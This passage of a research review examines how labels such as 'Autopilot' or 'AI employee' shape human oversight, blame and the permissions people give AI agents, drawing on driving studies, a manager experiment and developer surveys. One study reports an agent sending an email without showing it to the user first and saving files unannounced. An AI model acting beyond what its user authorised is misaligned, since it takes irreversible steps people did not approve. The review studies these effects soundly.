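Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Interviewers gave each driver the names of two driver-assistance systems, picked at random from five, without the brands, and asked what would be safe to do while using each. Drivers were most likely to call every behaviour safe when the name was "Autopilot", which Tesla uses. According to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*, 48%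 thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% for Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist".

About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance. The word alone may not account for the gap, though, because Tesla's system was already famous, and some drivers probably recognised the name and answered from what they had heard about the car. The survey also measured opinions about safety, and someone who thinks a behaviour is safe may never do it.

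Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, had 90 drivers use Cadillac's Super Cruise in a car with the manufacturer's logos covered. Half learned about the system as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed its abilities. Both versions contained the same essential safety information and nothing false. Participants got the information from a booklet, a video or a live demonstration, then answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a Maryland freeway.

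The videos differed in more than the name. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver sat smiling with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands in her lap near the wheel. The experiment therefore tests a whole style of marketing. Similarly, a company might introduce a "digital employee" with a launch event as well as a name.

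Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations described. The group was also significantly more confident in 7 of 18 questions about whether the car could control its speed and stay in its lane. With 26 questions and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such differences, but there were 15. Some of the confidence was misplaced, such as the belief that the car would slow down for a tollbooth. The group also said they were more willing to hold a phone conversation, eat or drive faster than usual while using the system.

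Yet 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to pay attention to the road at all times. The branding hardly affected their understanding of the rule, but it did affect what they thought the car could handle and what they were prepared to do while nominally following the rule. Similarly, managers in an office may all know that a human must review each payment, but those with an "AI employee" may feel freer to do the review while on a call.

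Driving the car did not correct the mistakes. Wherever people's answers about controlling the car changed significantly after the drive, they had become more confident. In the DriveAssist group, the share who wrongly believed the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The drive was smooth and on a quiet freeway, so it gave them no reason to doubt that belief.

Cameras recorded drivers' hands and feet, and near the halfway point of the drive the car handed back control without warning. People who had seen a live demonstration kept their hands and feet away from the controls the most and were least likely to respond promptly to the handover. Singer and Jenness report no comparable difference between the two names in their summary of the results. The set-up may have limited any effect of the name, because a researcher sat in the passenger seat and Super Cruise tracked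 the driver's gaze and gave escalating alerts to anyone who looked away for several seconds. Those alerts work the same under any name, as does the approval step in Microsoft's invoice agent.

Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator experiment that did measure attention. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust in a more automated system. Those given the trust-promoting version spent more time looking at another task, were less likely to step in when the automation performed questionably, responded more slowly to an urgent handover and were more likely to crash. This is the clearest evidence among the driving studies that a description can change how people supervise a system. But the material contained more than a name, and the system was Level 3, which is partly meant to let drivers look away from the road.

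Experience can weaken the effect of a misleading description when it exposes the error. In a 2013 experiment summarised by Singer and Jenness, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people an accurate, overly favourable or overly negative account of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Over three simulator trips in six weeks, their beliefs about its abilities became more accurate. Trust fell among those who had read the favourable account, and they ended up trusting the system least, much as the "professional" travel chatbot disappointed its users.

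People can also forget accurate warnings. When Beggiato and other colleagues had 15 people drive the same route ten times over two months, the participants tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered while driving. The invoice agent's most expensive failures are likely to be rare. A manager who learns in the first week that it does not compare bank details may have forgotten this by the time a fraudulent invoice arrives a year later, whatever the agent is called.

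### California's case against "Autopilot"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, treated Tesla's names for its driver-assistance features as a matter of consumer protection. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla advertised the features from May 2021 as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required" by the person in the driver's seat. The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, arguing that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

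After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law. According to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, the judge described a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

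Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, the California DMV announced on February 17 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", which puts the driver's duty into the label. But it also sued to overturn the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* dates the complaint to February 13 and reports Tesla's argument that the DMV never proved the names had misled consumers. The lawsuit appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

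Tesla has had more success against a separate private lawsuit. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

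The DMV's decision shows that a regulator can treat an automated system's name as a misleading claim about what the system does. The decision doesn't measure how drivers behave, but researchers could do so by comparing how long drivers looked away from the road before and after the name change. The software would need to be the same in both periods, and the comparison would have to account for the many owners who will keep saying "Autopilot" out of habit.

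### From conversation to action

The driving studies apply best to AI agents because in both cases the machine acts and a person has to catch its failures, but the incentives differ. A driver who stops watching may die, so a name that makes errors seem slightly less likely should rarely make inattention worthwhile. A manager who doesn't check an invoice risks part of the blame for losing someone else's money, and a small change in how likely errors seem may decide whether they check. A label could therefore affect supervision more in an accounts department than on a freeway. Drivers also tend to find out about a failure within seconds, while a wrong payment may go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

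The travel chatbot gave information and left the decision to the user. Khadpe and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to whether a firm will try an agent and keep it than to how well anyone will check it. The experiment on motives has the same limit because it was about conversation. Langer and colleagues did ask about systems that make decisions, but their participants judged them from the outside and weren't responsible for supervising them. Epstein and colleagues' participants were bystanders too. They are more like the colleagues or customers who hear about a wrong payment afterward than the manager who signed it.

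Most of this research also predates capable AI agents. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a real conversational AI, but Khadpe and colleagues' chatbot was a person standing in for one, and the experiments on terminology and art used no working system. The human stand-in may be more like current AI than a real chatbot from 2020 would have been, since current models can also handle a travel booking competently. The audience has changed more, because people who use AI every day bring their own expectations, which a one-line description may not easily change. Wiles and colleagues' experiment with managers is more recent and closer to office work.

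In all of these studies, the researchers or the manufacturer had already decided what the machine could do. Participants did not choose which databases the travel assistant could search or which roads Super Cruise could drive on. The results concern oversight and perceived accountability, and provide no evidence about whether a label changes the access people give.

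## Do managers check an “AI employee” less closely than an “AI tool”?

In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers on average reviewed the same flawed documents about equally well whether they read that an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee had drafted them. The label did seem to matter for the minority of managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisation chart. That finding got most of the press coverage, although the evidence for it is much weaker than for the average result.

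The paper has gone through several versions. The preliminary draft of March 2026 was subtitled "Evidence on Oversight and Accountability". Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, describes the July 1 version, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". In November the blogger Ragnar Heil described a newer version by Wiles and colleagues, "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability". The central result, that the label "AI employee" reduced error detection at firms with agents on their charts, hardly changed. The reduction was 16% in the March and July versions and 17% in the one Heil read. The more detailed figures below are from the March draft.

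### What managers said about their firms

The survey covered 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in human resources (HR) or finance at private companies. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that they came from the United States, Canada and the European Union. A research firm recruited them through a network of professionals, so they may not be typical of managers in general. Of the respondents, 31% said their organisation's leadership presents AI as a teammate or employee, while 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation chart.

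Managers at firms that put AI agents on their organisation chart were more likely than other managers to say that their organisation frames AI as a tool (76%, compared with 56%). They were also more likely to say that it frames AI as a teammate (51%, compared with 24%). Since 76% and 51% add up to 127%, at least 27% of them must have reported both. They were also more likely to say that their organisation discourages people from using AI (18%, compared with 9%). Perhaps these firms talk about AI more in general.

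The chart question was also fairly broad. Managers reported whether their company lists AI agents on "org and/or work charts", with agents defined as "software or tools that take on tasks or roles", so a workflow diagram with a box for a piece of software could count. About half of the managers who answered yes did not say that their firm frames AI as a teammate, so a place on the chart is a poor measure of what people think an agent is.

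### The same drafts, three authors

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Everyone had 20 minutes to get through as many of five documents as they could, highlighting and commenting on anything that looked wrong.

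Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that "ALEX-3, your AI employee" had drafted them, and that ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The human employee group read nearly the same thing about a person called Alex, a recent hire who had held a similar job at another company.

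The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are real errors. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/20, or 0.40, which gives an F1 of 0.50. Flagging every line would catch every error but with very low precision, while flagging only one obvious mistake would give perfect precision but very low recall, so either approach would get a poor F1 score.

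Krass describes the result for firms with agents on their org charts as a 16% fall in "monitoring intensity", but F1 measures accuracy rather than effort. A manager could spend just as long on a document and find less in it.

Managers also decided whether to request another reviewer. Nearly all did when there was no penalty for asking, so Wiles and colleagues asked again in a version the draft calls "costly", with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system, and answered questions about how AI should be used.

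### Results for all managers

The tool group had an average F1 of 0.48. The AI employee group scored 0.003 lower and the human employee group 0.001 lower. These estimates are precise enough to rule out a large average effect. For the AI employee label, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 lower to about 0.03 higher, so if the label makes managers less accurate on average, it probably lowers their scores by less than 10%.

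The other averages did not change much either. In the tool group, 46% made the costly request for another review, and the AI employee label raised this by 2 points. That estimate is less precise, and the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point fall to an 11-point rise. The manager's own share of accountability fell by 1.5 points from 59%, and the AI's share rose by 3 points from 14%. The rise in the AI's share fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

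Inattention doesn't explain these results very well, because most managers noticed the label. When asked who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group and 89% of the AI employee group answered correctly. Confusion among the rest would have made any effect look somewhat smaller. Some managers may have read the label without believing it, since most worked at firms with no AI agents on the org chart.

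Managers in every group missed most of the errors. The tool group caught 41% on average, and the other groups did about the same. The time limit may have contributed, but for a firm worried about the quality of human review, the number of missed errors is a bigger problem than whether the AI is called a "tool" or an "employee".

Some accounts of the study omit the average result. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (MIT Technology Review), O'Donnell (2026) wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee, but did not mention that this applied only to some managers. A summary for business readers by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who ran the study with Wiles, also omits this condition.

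### Firms with agents on their charts

The table compares managers at firms that list AI agents on their org charts with managers at other firms. The figures for the two employee groups are approximate because they are the tool group's averages plus the draft's estimated effects.

| Outcome | Type of firm | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | Agents on chart | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
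| | Other | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Costly request for another review | Agents on chart | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| | Other | 45% | 42% | 48% |
| Accountability given to self | Agents on chart | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| | Other | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| Accountability given to the AI | Agents on chart | 19% | 27% | 0% |
| | Other | 12% | 14% | 0% |

At firms with AI agents on their org charts, the "AI employee" label lowered managers' F1 score from 0.44 to 0.37, the 16% fall reported in headlines. It also raised the rate of costly requests for further review from 50% to 72%. Managers assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. At other firms, the label made little difference to any of these measures.

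Both parts of F1 fell. Managers at firms with agents on their charts caught about 37% of the errors when a tool had supposedly written the drafts, and about 30% when an AI employee had. The share of their flags that marked real errors also fell, from about 70% to 62%. The fall in both suggests that they read less carefully. Giving up early would also have made them catch fewer errors, but it probably wouldn't have made their flags less accurate.

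The word "employee" cannot be the whole explanation, because managers treated a human employee's drafts differently. At firms with agents on their charts, managers reviewed the human's work most accurately and were least likely to ask for help with it. Dunham writes that only the human employee group got careful scrutiny, but this is true only at those firms. Across the whole sample, managers reviewed a person's drafts no better than a tool's.

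Wiles and colleagues think the label shifts perceived blame, and the accountability figures fit this. Managers' confidence in signing off did not detectably rise, which is some evidence against the explanation that they trust an "AI employee" more, although the researchers asked about confidence only after the review.

### How strong is the evidence?

The draft does not report how many of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on their charts. If the proportion was the same as in the survey, there were about 190, or roughly 60 in each of the three groups. Estimates from groups this small are uncertain. The label's effect on F1 was 8.4 points worse at these firms than elsewhere (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). For costly requests, the difference was 25 points (interval 8 to 42). The intervals for both accountability measures just include zero.

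Statistically significant results from small groups also tend to overstate the true effect. With this much uncertainty, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in F1 only if the true difference was about 11 points or more. A smaller true difference would reach significance mainly when luck made it look bigger. A repeat of the experiment would therefore probably find a smaller effect.

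It is unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. They registered the experiment on January 6, 2026, three days before it began. (The draft dates the fieldwork to January 2025, apparently by mistake, since the ethics exemption is from December 2025.) The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, preferences about governance, and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes. It does not mention organisation charts or perceived accountability. The detailed analysis plan is not public and may cover both, but Heil writes that the split by organisation chart was not the primary split the researchers registered.

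Wiles and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look at charts. They argue that people take a category seriously only once an organisation builds it into its formal structure. They also split the managers by daily AI use, firm size and whether they worked in technology. None of these splits produced the same pattern, so the chart is less likely to be just a stand-in for one of those differences.

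However, each extra split raises the chance of a fluke. The estimates imply a p-value of about 0.03 for accuracy (F1), meaning that a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if the label had the same effect at both kinds of firm. For costly requests for review, the p-value is about 0.004. If all four splits had seemed equally promising beforehand, a strict correction would multiply these p-values by four, to about 0.13 and 0.016. The increase in requests would still be significant at the 5% level, but the fall in accuracy would not.

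At firms with up to 1,000 employees, the AI employee label raised the AI's share of accountability by 5.5 points, a clearer result than the one for firms with agents on their charts. Yet these managers reviewed the documents just as accurately and were no more likely to ask for another reviewer. With so many comparisons, this result could also be due to chance. If it is real, managers can hold an AI more accountable without checking its work less closely.

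Managers saw one of the three descriptions at random, so if the effect at firms with AI agents on their charts is real, the description caused it. But the experiment did not randomly assign which firms have such charts, so it doesn't show that adding agents to a chart makes managers more sensitive to the label. Managers at these firms may have worked with dependable agents and learned to check them less. "AI employee" would then remind them of that experience, and the chart itself might have no effect.

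The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The AI employee had a name, a place in the reporting line and six months on the team, while managers had only recently started using the tool. Six months without a serious failure is a reason to check less under either label. The tool group also read that "you used an AI tool", which makes the manager the author of the drafts, whereas the AI employee group was reviewing someone else's work.

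The human employee group partly addresses this problem. Alex had the same six months with the team, reporting line and place on the chart, but at firms with agents on their charts, managers reviewed Alex's work at least as well as the tool's, so those details alone do not reduce accuracy. They might still reduce it for software, if managers expect a program that has worked for six months to keep working but expect a person's performance to vary. In a cleaner experiment, all managers would read that ALEX-3 drafted the documents after six months with the team, and only its label, "an AI tool" or "an AI employee", would differ.

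The draft's appendix repeats the main analysis with the human employee as the point of comparison. The key estimates are identical because the statistical model is the same one rearranged, so the appendix is a useful way to present the results but doesn't provide a second test of them.

Missing reviews are a smaller concern. Only 713 of the 813 managers have an F1 score, mostly because the rest submitted no documents. About 12% of the tool group failed to submit, and the rates in the other two groups were within 2 percentage points of that, so missing reviews probably did not create the result. But the scores leave out some managers who may have checked the least. About a third of the people in the original survey also did not return for the experiment.

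### Asking for another reviewer

In her interview with Dunham, Wiles said of managers who asked for another review, "They're just kind of kicking it down the road." According to Heil, the newer version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect. Kropp told Fortune that people were in effect becoming lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology.

But asking for help is sensible for managers who have missed most of the errors, and the rules of the experiment rewarded them for it. At firms with agents on their charts, managers who were told about an AI employee caught only about 30% of the errors on average. Wiles and colleagues counted a decision as matching the manager's performance if the manager caught few errors and asked for a review, or caught many and did not ask. In the tool group, 58% of decisions matched. At firms with agents on their charts, the AI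 employee label raised the rate by about 17 points.

This doesn't prove that the managers knew how badly they had done. Suppose 80% of managers catch fewer than half of the errors and so should ask for another review. If half of all managers ask, chosen at random, their decisions will match their performance 50% of the time. If 72% ask, also at random, the rate rises to 63%, because asking is the right decision for most managers. Much of the improvement could have come simply from more managers asking. A separate measure comparing managers' decisions with their own assessment of their performance showed no clear change.

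Whether the extra reviews make up for the weaker checking depends on who does them. As a rough illustration, suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the same share that managers at firms with agents on their org charts caught in drafts attributed to a tool. With the tool label, the first reading catches 37% of the errors and half of the drafts get a second reading, so the two readings together catch about 49%. With the AI employee label, the first reading catches only 30%, but 72% of the drafts get a second reading, and the total is again about 49%. The firm would catch about the same share of errors but pay for 44% more second reviews.

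If the second reviewer finds only 20% of the remaining errors, the totals are 43% and 40%, so the label would also lower quality somewhat. A second reviewer might do that badly if each person assumed the other would do the real checking. The experiment does not show whether the label affects final quality because, as Heil reports, the researchers did not observe the later review or the finished documents' quality.

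### How much authority managers would give the AI

The label did not detectably change how much authority managers were willing to give an AI. Managers recommended how a company should deploy an assistant like the one in their scenario, choosing from options that ranged from full autonomy to not using it at all. In the tool group, 43% favoured letting it make at least some decisions. The share was about 6 points higher in the AI employee group, a difference that could be due to chance, and the gap was about the same at firms with and without agents on their organisation charts.

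A small effect is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 13. Answers to the same question differed much more for the human employee. About 66% of managers in that group would let an assistant like Alex make at least some decisions, 23 points more than in the tool group.

This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring access, and it is only a recommendation. An administrator deciding on specific permissions might respond to the label differently from a manager giving a general opinion.

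The label had a clearer effect on managers' comfort with managing an AI employee. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable doing so, and the AI employee label raised this by 11 points. The label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, but 89% of the tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. It also barely changed the share who would rather invest in the AI system than hire more people, which was about 88% in the tool group.

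Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also write in their business summary that treating AI as an employee erodes professional identity and trust. The evidence for this in the March draft comes from the survey, not the experiment. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. But companies that talk this way may also be the ones planning to replace people, which would worry managers whatever their leaders called AI. In the experiment, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity.

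### An AI teammate compared with a human one

In four studies of how responsibility is divided between a person and a teammate, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) found that the person's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. This seems at first to contradict the idea that people shift responsibility onto AI.

Both findings can be true because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of an AI. Suppose a manager accepts 60% of the responsibility for an invoice prepared with an AI tool, 55% for one prepared by an "AI employee" and 45% for one prepared by a human clerk. Renaming the tool would lower the manager's share by 5 points, and replacing the clerk with the AI employee would raise it by 10. Someone who saw only one of these comparisons could conclude that AI reduces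 human responsibility or that it increases it, depending on which one they saw.

The experiment with managers also included a human employee, Alex, so its results can be read the way Nyilasy and colleagues read theirs. At firms without agents on their charts, managers gave themselves about 62% of the accountability when the AI, ALEX-3, had drafted the documents and about 56% when Alex had. The gap of nearly 7 points is at the lower end of the range Nyilasy and colleagues found. When Alex had done the drafting, managers assigned much of the difference to their team, which presumably included Alex.

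The gap was reversed at firms with agents on their org charts, where managers accepted about 42% of the accountability for the AI employee's drafts and about 57% for the human's. The two studies point in opposite directions here, and the difference in comparisons can't explain it. Each group had only about 60 managers, so the reversal may be due to chance. If it isn't, people may keep responsibility when an AI teammate is a novelty and start to give it up once their firm treats such teammates as normal. Testing this would require following the same managers before and after their firm puts an agent on the chart.

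## When people grant an agent permissions, what do they go by?

In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, calling an AI an "employee" did not detectably change how much authority managers would give it. One possible reason is that people decide what an agent may do by looking at the task. Whatever the agent is called, reading a folder of invoices is usually harmless, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

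Studies of individual users mostly fit this explanation. People are much more willing to let an agent read something than delete it, and they want final approval before it does something that can't be undone. These studies show how much the features of a task matter, but none of them randomly assigned what the agent was called, so they don't rule out an effect of the label.

### What developers allow and refuse

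For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They then surveyed 115 practitioners. They asked the questions about permissions only to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

| Request or circumstance | Response | Share of 107 |
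|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| The access has clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| The user trusts the tool or its vendor | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
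| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root access (full control of the computer) | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Almost everything in the table concerns the action, the data or where the agent is working. The exception is trust in the tool or vendor. A label is most likely to matter here, because a name can affect trust. The setting also mattered, as 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

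Some of the refusals may be less firm than they sound. Most respondents said they would never let an agent see their email, but Microsoft's invoice agent cannot work without reading a mailbox. Someone who rules out email access in general may still allow it for a shared invoice address, which probably doesn't feel personal. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and many came from professional contacts and online communities. People with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part.

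### Sending an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. After each of five tasks with the agent, the students rated how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust (1 to 5) | Wish for approval (1 to 5) |
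|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

People wanted approval significantly more for the email than for any other task. The agent was the same throughout, so a change of category cannot explain the difference.

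Students were happy to let the agent go ahead with the submission check, even though the researchers had rated it as the task with the most at stake. The agent only picked out a file, which the student would still have to submit. With the email, the agent took the final step itself. One student said they had asked for the email to be sent but still expected the agent to show it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction with an agent that does the work well enough but goes further than the user would have authorised.

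It is hard to tell which feature of the email task mattered most. The message could not be recalled, it went to another person, and students thought the agent did this task least well. They also gave their ratings after watching the agent send the email without a preview, which probably made them favor requiring approval more strongly than if they had only been asked about a future email.

The amount of supervision students felt they had to provide did not differ significantly between tasks. They seem to have wanted to check the email before it went out more than they wanted to watch the agent throughout. For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be to let it match purchase orders on its own and have a person approve each payment. An agent may also need to tell users about small actions. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

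### Handing over everyday tasks

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults about a wider range of work. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios covering nine areas of life, and each person judged nine, one from each area. Everyone read the same definition of an AI agent, then rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

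The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Of the answers about mental health, 31.8% were "none", compared with 10.4% for travel.

The high score for communication can be consistent with the students' unease about email, because the survey asked how much of the work an AI should do, not whether it may finish the job without asking. One participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to get approval before confirming any of them. Someone like that could give communication a high score and still want to read every email before it went out.

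Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. A one-point increase in trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation, after adjusting for the area of life and people's other attitudes. Privacy worries differed considerably between areas but had no separate association with delegation. These are correlations between answers to the same survey, so reported trust may partly reflect what people already wanted the AI to do.

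Trust also depended on who did the work, averaging 3.02 out of 5 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both. The gap between the agent and the human was about half the gap between the areas where people trusted the agent most (learning, at 3.33) and least (mental health, at 2.49). But a human and an AI differ in more than name, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether renaming the same agent would change trust.

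### Predicting a person's next decision

If people go by the task, their decisions should be predictable without knowing what they call the agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model to predict whether a user would share a given piece of data. They recruited 205 people to "train" an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could pass to services such as a travel-booking site or a bank. Participants could always share the data, share it this time, refuse this time or always refuse. On average, they chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of requests about finance.

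In one study, participants received some requests for data that the task did not need. They shared it about 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, and about 38% when they realised it did not. Believing that data is necessary therefore seems to make people much more likely to share it, even when they are wrong.

The prediction model combined a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with collaborative filtering, a method common in film recommendations. The language model received a written description of the user's age, education, gender, experience with AI, trust in AI and attitude to privacy. It also received a list of the user's past decisions, each with what the user had asked for, the type of data, the name of the tool or agent requesting it and the user's answer. Collaborative filtering found people with similar answers and used their decisions to predict the user's missing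 answers. The language model also received the most confident of these predictions.

The combined model was right 85.1% of the time. A name like "Banking" gives some idea of what a service does, but nothing in the data identified the agent as an assistant, an employee or a contractor.

The model's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model made roughly half as many errors as that rule would have. Much of its success came from knowing the user's past decisions. Without them, its accuracy was only 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting "share". Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised it to 77.7%.

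Wu, Yang and colleagues also tested the model only on the "always" and "never" answers. This left out more than half of all answers, which applied one time only. If a label can change a decision, it is more likely to do so when the person is undecided.

### When the category never varies

Every participant read about a personal assistant, so adding that label to the records would not have improved the model's predictions, because a feature that is the same for everyone can't help predict how their answers differ. People might still have answered differently for a contractor.

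For example, suppose people would let an "assistant" read the list of suppliers in 80% of cases and change a supplier's bank details in 20%. For a "contractor", the figures would be 60% and 10%. A study that used only the word "assistant" would find the 60-point difference between the tasks but miss the effect of the label, which is 20 points for the first task and 10 for the second.

The label could also affect what people think the task is. Two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, but whether a request seems to fit depends partly on what they think the agent is there to do. A request for suppliers' bank details may seem appropriate from an "accounts payable specialist" but excessive from an "invoice reader". Someone who judged requests only by whether they fit the task could therefore still give the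 two agents different access.

If researchers compare only people who thought the request fitted the task equally well, they will remove the part of the label's effect that works by changing perceived fit. It would be better to treat perceived fit as one of the outcomes.

### Different people, same task

In a survey of 203 developers, the autonomy they gave their coding agents varied more by developer than by activity. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked them to rate that autonomy in 11 activities, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Testing got a high rating from 53% of developers and planning from 34%. Average differences between activities accounted for 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6%.

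The remaining 70.3% could include measurement error and individual patterns, such as one developer closely supervising only the tests and another only the planning. The activities were also very broad. Testing might involve reading one file or changing a live database, which would need different permissions. In the OpenClaw study, by contrast, students rated an agent just after seeing exactly what it had done.

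Even so, factors unrelated to the activity could explain the result. Developers who see an agent as a colleague might give it more freedom in everything it does. Their experience, risk tolerance or employer's rules could also produce the same pattern, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Approving out of habit

Records of what people approve may not be better evidence of their preferences than surveys, because people often approve requests without thinking. Among the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time, a gradual loss of attention known as approval fatigue. The researchers think this figure is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first,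 but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with a deadline in three hours, would not read anything.

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Very different behaviour could produce this figure. If 1,000 requests include 50 that a careful user would reject, someone who rejects those 50 and, out of caution, 20 harmless ones approves 93%. Someone who rejects 70 harmless requests and approves all 50 bad ones also approves 93%.

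Approvals are also weak evidence about what someone wants in a particular case. Suppose people who are happy with an action approve it 99% of the time, and people who would object if they read the request properly still approve it 90% of the time because they click through. If a user is equally likely to be in either group, one approval raises the probability that they are happy with the action from 50% to only 52%. A refusal lowers it to 9%. Ten approvals in a row would raise it to 72% if each were a fresh decision, but would raise it much less if the user was repeating the same click.

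Software that learns from a user's past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as consent. The prediction model described above was trained on data from people in an 18-minute study who had just answered questions about privacy. Someone's clicks after a year of using an agent might be a much poorer guide to what they want to allow.

Developers who are careful in other ways still seem to approve agents' actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action this way. So did 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained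 after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not help much either. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules users wrote beforehand blocked fewer of these actions than approving each action or having a model review them. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask.

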